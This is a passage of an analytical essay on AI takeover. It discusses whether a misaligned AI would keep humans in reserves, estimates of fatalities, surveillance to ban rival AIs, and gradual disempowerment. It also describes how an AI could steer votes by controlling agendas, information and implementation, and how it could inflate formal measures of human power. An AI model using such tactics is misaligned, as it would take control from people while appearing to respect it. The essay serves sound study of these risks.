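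### A share of resources or a fixed amount

Even if an AI cares slightly about people, it is unclear how much it would give up to spare them. Let R be all the resources the AI could ever use, and let c be the amount it would give up by sparing people. One AI might give up as much as a fixed fraction s of its resources, so it would spare people if s > c/R. Another might value people's survival at a fixed amount v, so it would spare them if v > c. With modest resources, the two could make the same choice. But as R grows to billions of galaxies, c grows too, and the first AI might spare people when the second would not, because c could exceed v while c/R stays below s.

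Keeping people alive would reduce an AI's eventual resources mostly by delaying its growth, and the loss increases with the delay because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies permanently out of reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at probably well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and thinks it might be nearer a trillionth if the AI kept people only as uploads (software copies of their minds).

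An AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people could leave them a reserve. If it controlled four billion galaxies, a billionth would be four galaxies, or some 400 billion stars. One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't usually lead to spending a slight share of resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that makes an agent accept small losses in its actual decisions, which he thinks people often show. Even fairly utilitarian people, he wrote, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But he agreed that an AI concerned purely with the final arrangement of matter would not care about keeping people alive.

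Another reader gave figures that make the problem easier to see. Suppose that an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 unit of value and can get 1,000 units from a star. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it wouldn't kill them just to use the solar system. The reader concluded that it would also slow its expansion for them, but that is true only if the delay would lose it fewer than eight million stars. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars in the reachable universe, or 50,000 times less than a billionth. If the delay would lose it even a billionth of those stars, this AI would expand at full speed and let people die, although it would willingly have given them a star.

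Such an AI would lose far more from an early delay than from giving up some space. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt says that giving people a whole star after a few decades would be a negligible loss compared with the initial delay. He suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, move everyone into them, and then carry on expanding. Not destroying the Earth would delay it longer, probably by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. Christiano estimates that keeping the environment habitable would take about a month of delay.

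By this reckoning, an AI would give up nearly as much in the continent case as in the Earth case, because Australia depends on the same atmosphere and oceans as everywhere else. An AI that wanted to give up as little as possible would do better to boil the oceans, keep people in shelters for some decades and then settle them on a planet built for them. It could give them plenty of land by then, but it would have treated them terribly in the meantime.

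### How many people would die

Greenblatt's notes also give estimates, which he calls very speculative, of how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He counts as dead anyone whose mind an AI alters without informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as dying, and anyone who is uploaded but would object to it on reflection. He defines extinction as everyone dying, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

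| Cause | Chance that many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | A quarter of people die on average | 5% |

For industrial expansion, he puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AI is impatient, because rival AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never gets round to so minor a concern. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough, which he raises slightly because some AIs might care a lot and others might not want to expand quickly. Overall, he estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction and expects about 35 percent of people to die if extinction doesn't occur, so on average about half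 of humanity dies.

In an earlier discussion, which began in 2023, Greenblatt lowered his first estimates to a 40 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than half of all people and a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent. His 2025 estimate of the chance of extinction is slightly higher than the 20 percent figure, though it measures something slightly different. Much also depends on why an AI would spare people. Greenblatt gave about 60 percent of the weight to trade, in which distant civilisations or other powerful beings would compensate the AI for keeping people alive, and 40 percent to the AI's own preferences. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that an AI would care in this way, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

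Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thinks an AI might kill great numbers of people in the fight for control, or might care about them but fail to coordinate with other AIs to protect them. He doesn't think pure indifference is the main reason for the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from their book's supplement, they say survival would be a miracle and would still leave people badly off, like someone who drinks poison and survives but is paralysed.

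In 2026, John Clark Levin published a reply to Greenblatt in which he expected either relatively few deaths or extinction. He doubted that industry would kill people as a side effect, because they would fight back. He also expected that some misaligned AIs wouldn't base their decisions on how many galaxies they would lose, and might start killing people after a discovery upset their picture of the world. Including futures without a takeover, he gave a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than one percent of people and a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. If there is a takeover, he expected about 89 percent of people to die.

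These figures assume a takeover, but some estimates of the danger do not. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That figure accounts for the possibility that no AI ever takes over, so comparing it with Greenblatt's 25 percent doesn't show that Hubinger is more hopeful.

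None of these estimates is specifically about reserves. Levin's 29 percent includes both extinction and a zoo, and Greenblatt counts people in shelters as survivors whether or not they govern anything. The totals also come from multiplying personal judgments, so the steps are more informative than the totals. Anyone who thinks an AI is unlikely to care about people can replace the 85 percent and follow the rest of the calculation.

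### The case for comfortable disempowerment

Nesov predicts in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that people will live comfortably on a tiny share of the universe, which is closer to a prediction of reserves. One of his reasons is that AIs would have no use for people. Species now die out when preserving them takes too many resources, and factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them. A mature superintelligence could get anything people provide more easily in other ways, so it would have no practical motive to treat them badly. Once it had assigned them some resources, it could also give them excellent technology and infrastructure with almost no further resources, because only matter and energy would be scarce for it.

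Nesov thinks the slight caring his forecast requires might plausibly come from training on human writing, or from alignment work that only partly succeeds. He compares it with how people would treat an octopus civilisation, which most probably wouldn't want to go extinct if saving it took almost no resources and was completely safe.

Some readers thought the conditions too delicate. One called them a "very fragile equilibrium", because an AI that valued people slightly less would use their resources for something else, and one that valued them somewhat more would share real power with them. Another repeated Yudkowsky's point about Arnault but noted an exception, that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the ocean floor. Rich people do spend money on things that bring them no obvious gain, but the beneficiaries don't choose what gets funded. An AI might feel about humanity as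 Bezos felt about the engines, and people would still have no say in whether it kept them as a society, a museum or a set of files.

Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is conspicuous and that an AI could spare the resources to save it. This makes some kind of preservation more plausible, but it is a weaker argument for self-government.

### Why the AI would forbid rivals

An AI that left people to themselves would have to consider that they had already built one superintelligence and might build another, which might compete with it for the same galaxies.

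People who debate AI risk online disagree about how serious a threat a ruling AI would face if the people it spared trained an AI of their own. One participant argued that the ruling AI would have vastly more computing power than people could assemble on Earth, so it could easily defeat anything they trained and wouldn't need to watch them closely. Another was less sure, arguing that an army of a billion could easily defeat a hundred soldiers, but nobody knows whether an AI with a trillion times the computing power of a smaller AI could defeat it as easily. This participant added that the smaller AI could matter without being a mortal threat, because a ruling AI that was nearly indifferent to people would prefer to kill everyone if guarding against the smaller AI took notably more resources.

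A ban on rivals would therefore probably be a condition of the reserve's existence, at least under an AI that cared only slightly about people. If the AI could enforce the ban effectively with few resources, it could leave people alone. An AI whose target required the reserve couldn't resort to killing people, but it might enforce the ban even more strictly, since a rival could destroy the people it was protecting.

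Another participant in the same debate suggested that the AI could enforce its rules by assigning each person many small police drones, which would watch them continually and physically restrain them if necessary. It could also build controls into every computer and robot. People could then go about their lives with tremendous wealth and technology, and the system would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources. It would be far more intrusive than Tegmark's Gatekeeper, but harder to evade.

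A sceptic answered that such a system might have to work for 10³⁶ years, during which a mathematical genius might work out the principles of AI in their head, then find a hidden place or an unfamiliar material in which to run it. Parents might also raise children with engineered intelligence. An AI guarding against these possibilities would have to do more than inspect computers. It would also seek some control over genetics, and perhaps over what people taught their children.

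So the ban would restrict much more than a single forbidden project. Even in the Earth case, the AI would probably limit chip factories and large computers, inspect research laboratories and have access to private conversations in which someone might be planning to break the rules. A parliament could still pass whatever laws it liked about schools or taxes, but it could not protect its citizens from this surveillance.

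### What a stable order would need

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider how much control an institution would need to survive if it had uncontested military and economic dominance and any number of loyal AI systems at least as capable as people. The institution could be run by people or by an AI. They think it could survive by preventing others from amassing enough weapons to threaten it and from escaping into space to build their own civilisation. If it relied on AI systems that were less capable than they could be, perhaps because their goals were more stable, it might also have to ban more capable ones.

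In the extreme version, the institution would assign one loyal AI to watch each person who might oppose it. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Cost is only a temporary constraint, though, because the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the surveillance would cost about $2 trillion to $120 trillion a year after one more decade, and an AI that had taken over the world's industry would also be much richer.

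They don't think so much surveillance would be necessary. A ruler whose police, soldiers and factory workers were all loyal AIs would have little to fear from dissidents, and so little reason to censor them. Past dictators needed people to obey orders and keep essential services running, and a general strike or an army mutiny could bring them down. In the continent case, the AI doesn't depend on anyone in Australia, so people could strike for as long as they liked without affecting it. That independence makes the AI more tolerant, but it also leaves people with less power.

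Such an order could also last far longer than any human government. Human regimes have fallen to foreign invaders, lost their founders to old age, or gone through coups and changes in technology that favoured new values. A single dominant AI would have no foreign enemies on Earth and would not age. It could store many digital copies of its goals and correct any damaged copy to match the majority, which could keep the goals the same for billions of years. It could keep copies in enough places that no local accident would destroy them all. If dust from an asteroid impact blocked the Sun for several years, it could run on nuclear power.

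Preserving a goal is easier than ensuring that a system that keeps learning still follows it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the ruler could frequently reset its AIs to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the rest. When a hard question arose, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them argue. A very cautious ruler could also halt progress in philosophy, or in technology generally, to avoid encountering anything its original goals didn't cover. Such a halt would also apply to people in a reserve if the AI thought their ideas might affect its own systems.

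Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. They think it more likely than not that one could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are less certain that the AIs' values would never shift, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Their argument also assumes that the ruler has AIs that reliably want what it wants. If an AI took over against people's wishes, people must have failed to build such AIs, and the AI would face the same problem when it built its successors. Nesov thinks that early AIs might recognise this and stop building more powerful ones, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to do it safely.

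If the AI did solve the problem, it could use the same techniques to preserve its promises to people. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals for millions of years, including making future decisions democratically and enforcing a ban on certain weapons. A charter that guaranteed Australia its parliament could last as long as the ban on rival AIs. Finnveden and colleagues also note that a ruler who had made revolution impossible could still let people change the system by voting. But an AI probably wouldn't let people vote on the ban on rival AIs, since repealing it might bring about the rival that the AI feared.

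If the AI failed to prevent value drift, the reserve would be in more danger than the AI's rule. An AI with a strong interest in galaxies and a slight interest in people would probably still want galaxies after its values shifted a little, but its interest in people could vanish. In Nesov's account, people's long-term survival therefore depends on AIs that can keep their own values and those of their descendants from drifting.

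Even a perfectly stable order would eventually have to deal with changes in the Sun. Finnveden and colleagues report predictions that these changes will kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, and that the Sun will engulf the planet several billion years after that. If people controlled only Earth, they could decide to leave, but everywhere they might go would already belong to the AI.

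## Human control limited to a list of decisions

In this arrangement, people vote on a fixed list of matters and leave everything else to the AI. Even on the listed matters, a vote settles what happens only if the voters had real alternatives and accurate information, and someone then carries out the decision. An AI that picks the alternatives, supplies the information or carries out the decisions could respect every vote and still get the outcome it prefers.

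### Writing the list

Whoever writes the list can fill it with decisions they don't care about. An AI that wants land, energy and computer chips would lose nothing by letting people decide whom to marry or which novels children read at school. People might care more about those decisions than about almost anything else, so the list could seem generous to them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Tale of the Slave* (1974) tells a story in nine steps. A slave starts out under a brutal master. The master becomes kinder, and later lets his slaves work in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. Then he hands his authority over one of them, "you", to the other 10,000, who vote on what you must do. They let you join their discussions, and then let you cast a vote that counts only if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened. Finally they count your vote along with theirs.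 Nozick asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave. He also remarks that a single master might let a slave decide any issue concerning the slave that the master didn't care about at all. An AI that lets people decide only the matters it doesn't care about is in the same position as that master.

The blog post *A Heap of Slavery* takes the intended answer to be "none of them" and denies that the argument relies merely on small steps. Such an argument would be weak, because adding pebbles one at a time eventually makes a heap even though no single pebble does. The tale is probably persuasive because every step changes how kind the masters are, how many there are or how politely they listen, while somebody else can still decide what the slave must do. If such power is illegitimate, philosophers call subjection to it "domination", whether or not anyone uses the power.

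Essential Scholars (2023) reads the last step of Nozick's story as ordinary democratic society, in which the slave is freer than before but still unfree. Most people don't believe that voters in a democracy are slaves, and they can reasonably reply that every citizen has the same vote and nobody has authority over the result. That reply doesn't help when people control only a list of decisions, because the AI is outside the vote and chose what people vote on. Nozick's story could therefore describe the list even if he was wrong about democracy.

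People can leave most decisions to somebody else without losing power. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates but can take the job back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter the objectives, rules and authority they have handed over. On its account, surviving humans are permanently disempowered if they lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic means of getting it back. People who wrote the list and could add to it would keep that ability, however short the list was. In the case considered here, the AI has the final say over the list, so people lack that ability.

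### Naming people's powers or the AI's

A list can name the decisions people make and leave the rest to the AI, or name the decisions the AI makes and leave the rest to people. The two kinds of list could divide power identically at first. But a new kind of decision would appear on neither, so it would go to the AI under the first and to people under the second.

Suppose public life consists of 400 matters, people and the AI each control 200, and the number of matters grows by 2 percent a year. After a century there are about 2,900. If the list names the matters people control and leaves the rest to the AI, people still control 200, which is now 7 percent of the total. If the list instead names the matters the AI controls, people control 93 percent.

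Counting every matter equally probably understates the difference. A list of public matters drawn up in 1900 would have omitted air travel, nuclear weapons and computing, which became more important than much of what was on it. An AI that does most of the world's research would also create most new matters, so it could extend its own authority just by inventing things.

Wales has used both kinds of list. After a referendum in 2011, the Welsh assembly could pass laws on subjects that the UK Parliament had listed, such as agriculture, education and health. The Wales Act 2017 replaced this conferred-powers model with a reserved-powers model, which came into force in April 2018. The assembly, now called the Senedd, can legislate on anything that the UK Parliament hasn't reserved to itself. The reserved matters include defence, foreign affairs, immigration and nuclear energy.

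A dispute over farm wages shows how the older model worked. In 2013 the Welsh assembly passed a bill to keep a system of setting farm workers' pay that the UK government was abolishing. The government's law officer objected that the bill was about employment, which wasn't on the assembly's list of powers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court upheld the bill because it was also, fairly and realistically, about agriculture, which was on the list. Wales won because a court independent of both governments read the list broadly. If an AI ruled and people controlled only a list of decisions, they would have to take such a dispute to the AI, or to a court whose rulings the AI could ignore.

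Residual power didn't give Wales everything it might have wanted, either. Parliament in London wrote the list of reserved matters and included employment rights, with an exception for the farm wages law. A more serious problem is that courts can interpret the listed powers broadly. The US constitution gives the federal government certain powers and leaves the rest to the states or the people. But in 1942, in *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Supreme Court decided that Congress's power over trade between states extended to wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals. A list that gave the AI only one item, such as "security" or "preventing rival AIs", could expand in the same way until people's residual power covered very little.

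### Five energy plans

Suppose energy is on the people's list and their assembly must decide how to generate electricity for the next 30 years. The AI works out 400 plans that would meet demand. Depending on the plan, between 0 and 60 percent of the electricity would go to the AI's own computers. The AI discards every plan that would give it less than 40 percent, picks five of the rest and sends them to the assembly.

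| Plan | Household price per unit | Main effect on the landscape | AI's share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 11 cents | Six large stations on the coast | 42% |
| Offshore wind | 12 cents | Turbines visible from beaches | 41% |
| Solar and batteries | 9 cents | Panels across a desert | 44% |
| Geothermal | 10 cents | Drilling in the mountains | 43% |
| Gas with carbon capture | 8 cents | New pipelines | 44% |

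The assembly hears witnesses and argues for months, and offshore wind wins easily. Nobody has bribed or misled the members, and the plans they were offered differ in ways that matter, including what people pay and what they see from the beach. But the AI's share varies by only three percentage points among those plans, compared with 60 among all 400. If the members had seen all 400, they might have chosen a wind plan that gave the AI 5 percent and was cheaper for everyone else.

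Political scientists have argued about cases like this since the early 1960s. Robert Dahl studied who got their way in decisions about urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Applying his method to the energy vote would lead to the same conclusion, because the nuclear lobby lost this time but may win the next vote, and the AI overruled nobody.

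In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that power has a second face, which Dahl's method couldn't detect because it looked only at decisions. People also exercise power by limiting public decisions to issues that are safe for them, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. In the energy vote, the AI's share is the nondecision. Members may well have read it in the last column of the table, but they couldn't vote on it.

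An AI can control an agenda without scheming. No assembly can debate 400 plans, so somebody has to shorten the list, and the members would probably ask the AI to do it. How much control this gives the AI depends on the rule for shortening the list. The members could require the shortlisted plans to differ on every feature they name, including the AI's share, but they would have to know which features to name.

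They could also insist on an option to reject all five plans. How much this helps depends on what follows a rejection, as the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose that a typical member wants 100 gigawatts of capacity and judges any plan by how far it is from that figure. If the member's ideal is *m* and a rejection would leave *q*, the member will accept any amount *x* for which

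|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

Suppose a member wants 100 gigawatts of power. If old power stations are closing and a rejection would leave only 40 gigawatts, the member will accept up to 160, and the AI can take the extra 60 for itself. If a rejection would leave 90, the member will accept no more than 110. The AI could therefore gain a great deal by letting the old stations decay before the vote, even though members would still be free to reject its proposal.

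### What people know and want

A right to propose their own plans would help the members more, but to use it they would need engineers and data independent of the AI. Otherwise the AI could tell them, truthfully or not, that a plan giving it 5 percent would cause blackouts.

People would depend on a well-meaning AI too. In *What Success Might Look Like*, Juggins sketches a hopeful future in which Alice runs a company that has built a superintelligence. She can't follow its research, so Bob, a copy of the AI that works as her assistant, spends the night finding ways to explain it, and she bases her decisions on his demonstrations. AI also controls how people get information about everything else. Juggins considers Alice meaningfully in control. Bob describes effects that she can judge for herself, AIs from another company question his plans, and a human liaison officer gives Bob feedback.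 But Juggins concedes that the officer couldn't catch a superintelligence that intended to deceive him. Other AIs would have to do that, so Alice's control depends on most of them being honest.

The social theorist Steven Lukes described another way to win without a fight, by getting people to want what suits you. The assembly might see all 400 plans and still give the AI 44 percent, because years of lessons, films and news had made it seem natural for AIs to use most of the electricity. In the cases Bachrach and Baratz described, somebody has a grievance that never reaches the agenda, but here there may be no grievance at all. Lukes allows that the powerful may do this without intending or noticing it. An AI that only recommended whatever people enjoyed watching might produce the same result.

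This makes the list case hard to assess from outside. If people seem to vote contentedly for decades, the arrangement may suit them, the AI may have shaped their wishes, they may have given up wanting what they can't have, or they may be pretending. The anthropologist James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and prisoners, found that powerless people often feign consent in public and voice dissent in private. If the AI listened to private conversations to enforce its ban on rivals, people might have nowhere to dissent. A useful check would be to let some communities learn about the world from sources the AI doesn't control and see whether they vote differently, though the AI would have to permit it.

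### Carrying out the vote

Once the assembly has chosen offshore wind, the AI has to build it, because it owns the ships, factories and cables. The plan doesn't specify where each turbine goes, which places get power first or who goes without in a shortage. Every decision leaves details like these open, and whoever carries it out decides them. The AI could connect its own computers in the first year and the last towns in the twentieth without violating anything the assembly approved.

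Ministers also depend on civil servants to carry out their decisions, but they can dismiss an obstructive official, hire a contractor, or learn from an unhappy employee that something is wrong. An AI's workforce may consist of copies that agree with one another, so no unhappy employee would report a problem, and no contractor could replace the AI. A human assembly could vote again, but the same AI would carry out the new decision. People would have more leverage if they kept some engineers and shipyards of their own, even slow and expensive ones, because they could use them if the AI did a worse job.

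### Losing influence without a takeover

People could end up in much the same position without any AI seizing power or writing a list of decisions for them to control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need human work and thought to function, which restrains even a government that rigs its elections. If AI takes over that work, people lose the second kind of influence and have to rely on deliberate choices such as voting.

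Each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and lobby for rules that let them replace more. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI-made entertainment and news change what those citizens ask for. Legislators consult AI about which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. They keep their formal authority, but over time they approve decisions more often than they make them. Kulveit and colleagues think that decision-makers who resist will lose out to those who don't, and that the process could end in human extinction, since people need substantial resources to live.

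*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Heads of state and of AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The essay therefore predicts that a small group of people would end up with power. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim about extinction, but in either future ordinary voters would still vote without being able to affect the outcome.

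In an online exchange about the paper, a supporter imagined two teams of people and AIs competing for power. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but adds that its people must stay in charge. The supporter expected Team A to win but its people to lose control. A critic answered that if the AIs really do what their people want, Team B's AI can seek power just as hard and let its people decide how to use that power, so the condition hardly slows Team B down.

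The critic also considered what would happen if nobody had solved alignment yet. Suppose that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three, and that B spends a month on safety work with an even chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than a month, so its people win and stay in charge with probability 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, down from 1/2. B suffers this loss only once. If keeping people in charge slowed B every year, the losses would compound. A team that lost 2 percent of its relative power annually would have 13 percent of it left after a century. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether making AI safe slows a team once or every year.

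Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies provoked movements, counter-movements and sudden changes of direction, and he expects AI to do so even before it becomes very powerful. He is probably right that people will resist. But resistance works best while employers and armies still need people, so his argument is more reassuring about the early stages than the late ones.

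### Whether personal AIs would prevent it

Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes giving everyone a capable AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests at their direction. It could invest their savings as skilfully as anyone else's are invested, and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models, so that firms could compete to offer the most loyal representative. He thinks such representatives would resolve most of the problem if people had them before they lost their power.

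A loyal representative would help with the energy vote. It could look for the other 395 plans, check the claim about blackouts and notice that the AI's share never changed. But it couldn't build a wind farm or put a new matter on the list.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, doubts that personal AI representatives would be enough even without a ruling AI, because states and corporations would have them too. Today a person who sues a large company faces better lawyers but can still outwit them, since everyone thinks with human brains. Once thinking can be bought in quantity, the person has a cheap model and the company has the best one running at full power. Corporate AIs could also share plans easily, while millions of personal AIs would serve people with different aims. Kulveit thinks representatives help at the margin, but that people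 would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

Others doubted the timing of Greenblatt's proposal. One reader argued that while human skill still matters, people with money and legal departments will use AI better than everyone else, and that ordinary people will already have lost by the time AI is strong enough to make skill irrelevant. The reader also asked what a representative could do for a worker with nothing left to bargain with. A second reader answered that the powerful are not one group, and that rivals among them would have reasons to defend parts of the system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some support to the worry about timing, since it predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AIs.

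Loyal assistants can also harm people they don't serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined simulations in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues their own goals. Even without malicious intent, the assistant could reduce the bystander's ability to reach those goals. How often this happened varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants weren't always worse. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a well-chosen objective could let a representative help its user without disempowering the neighbours, though somebody would still have to choose that objective for billions of representatives.

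### Guarantees for single decisions

Kulveit and colleagues also discuss rules that require human oversight of key decisions, which they regard as a stopgap. European data protection law already has such a rule, which gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The obvious way around it is to have a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the agency's automated score is itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

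The best-known promise of this kind came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That single decision belongs on the list, because a machine's error there could kill hundreds of millions of people. The promise covers only the decision itself, whereas the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

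The word "informing" matters because a president may have only minutes to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If a machine had judged the warning in his place and passed it on as confirmed, the Soviet leaders would have kept full control of the decision but based it on false information.

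## What formal measures of human power record in a reserve

People can hold every vote that an AI has promised them and still decide very little, so counting votes is a poor test of whether an AI has respected human power. Some researchers propose measuring that power directly, as a number that an AI could calculate and protect. Under two of the main proposals, this number can rise when people enter a reserve, so forbidding an AI to lower it might not prevent reserves.

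### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

The older proposal dates from 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined a quantity they called empowerment. It is the channel capacity between someone's actions and the later state of the world. Engineers use channel capacity for the most information that a telephone line can carry. In this case the person's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what comes out at the other end. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, write it as

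max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the state after the last action, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions. I is the mutual information, which is how much an observer who saw only S′ would learn about A.

The scale set out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures power in bits. Someone whose actions change nothing has zero bits, and someone who can bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. A working light switch gives one bit. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting one time in ten, the figure drops to about 0.53.

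Empowerment measures what a person could do, whether or not they do it. It can be calculated without knowing what the person wants, which makes it attractive as a target for AI because people's goals are hard to infer and often change. But it does not measure whether the outcomes matter to anybody. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either let the person reach any of the goals, or block all four and let the person play with a board of seven useless switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so the board gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Being able to reach every goal gives 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the board. With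 more switches or more steps, the gap grows without limit. An AI could therefore raise the empowerment score of people in a reserve by giving them many trivial choices.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person could reach instead. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the measure and derived most of its formulas from axioms. A goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy the person. The capability C for a goal is the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, marked down by a constant factor for each step of delay. It allows for human mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. A person's individual power is

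I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The next formula combines everybody's power into a present total:

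P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, someone with 12 bits adds 1/4,096 to the sum and someone with no power adds 1, so one powerless person affects the total as much as 4,096 people with 12 bits each. A last formula combines these totals over time. In its simplest form it is

L = −log₂ Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP)

where the sum runs over future steps t. Since γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, later steps matter less, and η (eta) penalises periods of low power. The AI then favours actions that raise L. Heitzig and Potham want it to choose the better-scoring actions more often rather than always, in case the formulas miss something important about power.

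Four of their axioms matter most for reserves:

- Every possible state of the world belongs to at least one goal.
- Adding a goal that the person has no chance of reaching changes nothing.
- If the world consists of two parts that don't affect each other, a person's power is the sum of their power in each.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as the first doesn't end up with less than the second.

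The last axiom is about inequality among humans, and no axiom compares human power with the AI's. The formulas include the AI only through its effect on what people can reach. Heitzig and Potham remark that a figure for present human power lets one reason about the balance between humanity and AI, but they propose no figure for the AI's power.

In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot gains more control than a person even as the person's score rises. The robot opens a series of boxes, each full of switches that control separate aspects of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that the person can't use would only delay the next box. Suppose each box holds five switches and two have readable labels. After ten boxes the person controls 20 aspects of the world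 and the robot controls 30, and the person's score has gone up with every box. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power seeking. They consider it debatable whether a robot's gain in power is a problem when human power is growing too.

### A worked example in bits

In an example with invented numbers, before the AI takes over, each person can choose among 2¹⁰ outcomes in the territory that will become the reserve and 2² outcomes everywhere else. What happens in one area doesn't affect the other. In a rich reserve, the AI provides better medicine and machines, so each person can choose among 2¹⁵ outcomes inside, but the AI alone decides what happens outside. In a plain reserve, the AI also decides what happens outside, but it improves nothing inside.

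| | Outcomes a person can choose inside | Outcomes a person can choose outside | Power, counting all goals | Power, counting only goals about the inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 2¹⁰ | 2² | 12 bits | 10 bits |
| Rich reserve | 2¹⁵ | 1 | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| Plain reserve | 2¹⁰ | 1 | 10 bits | 10 bits |

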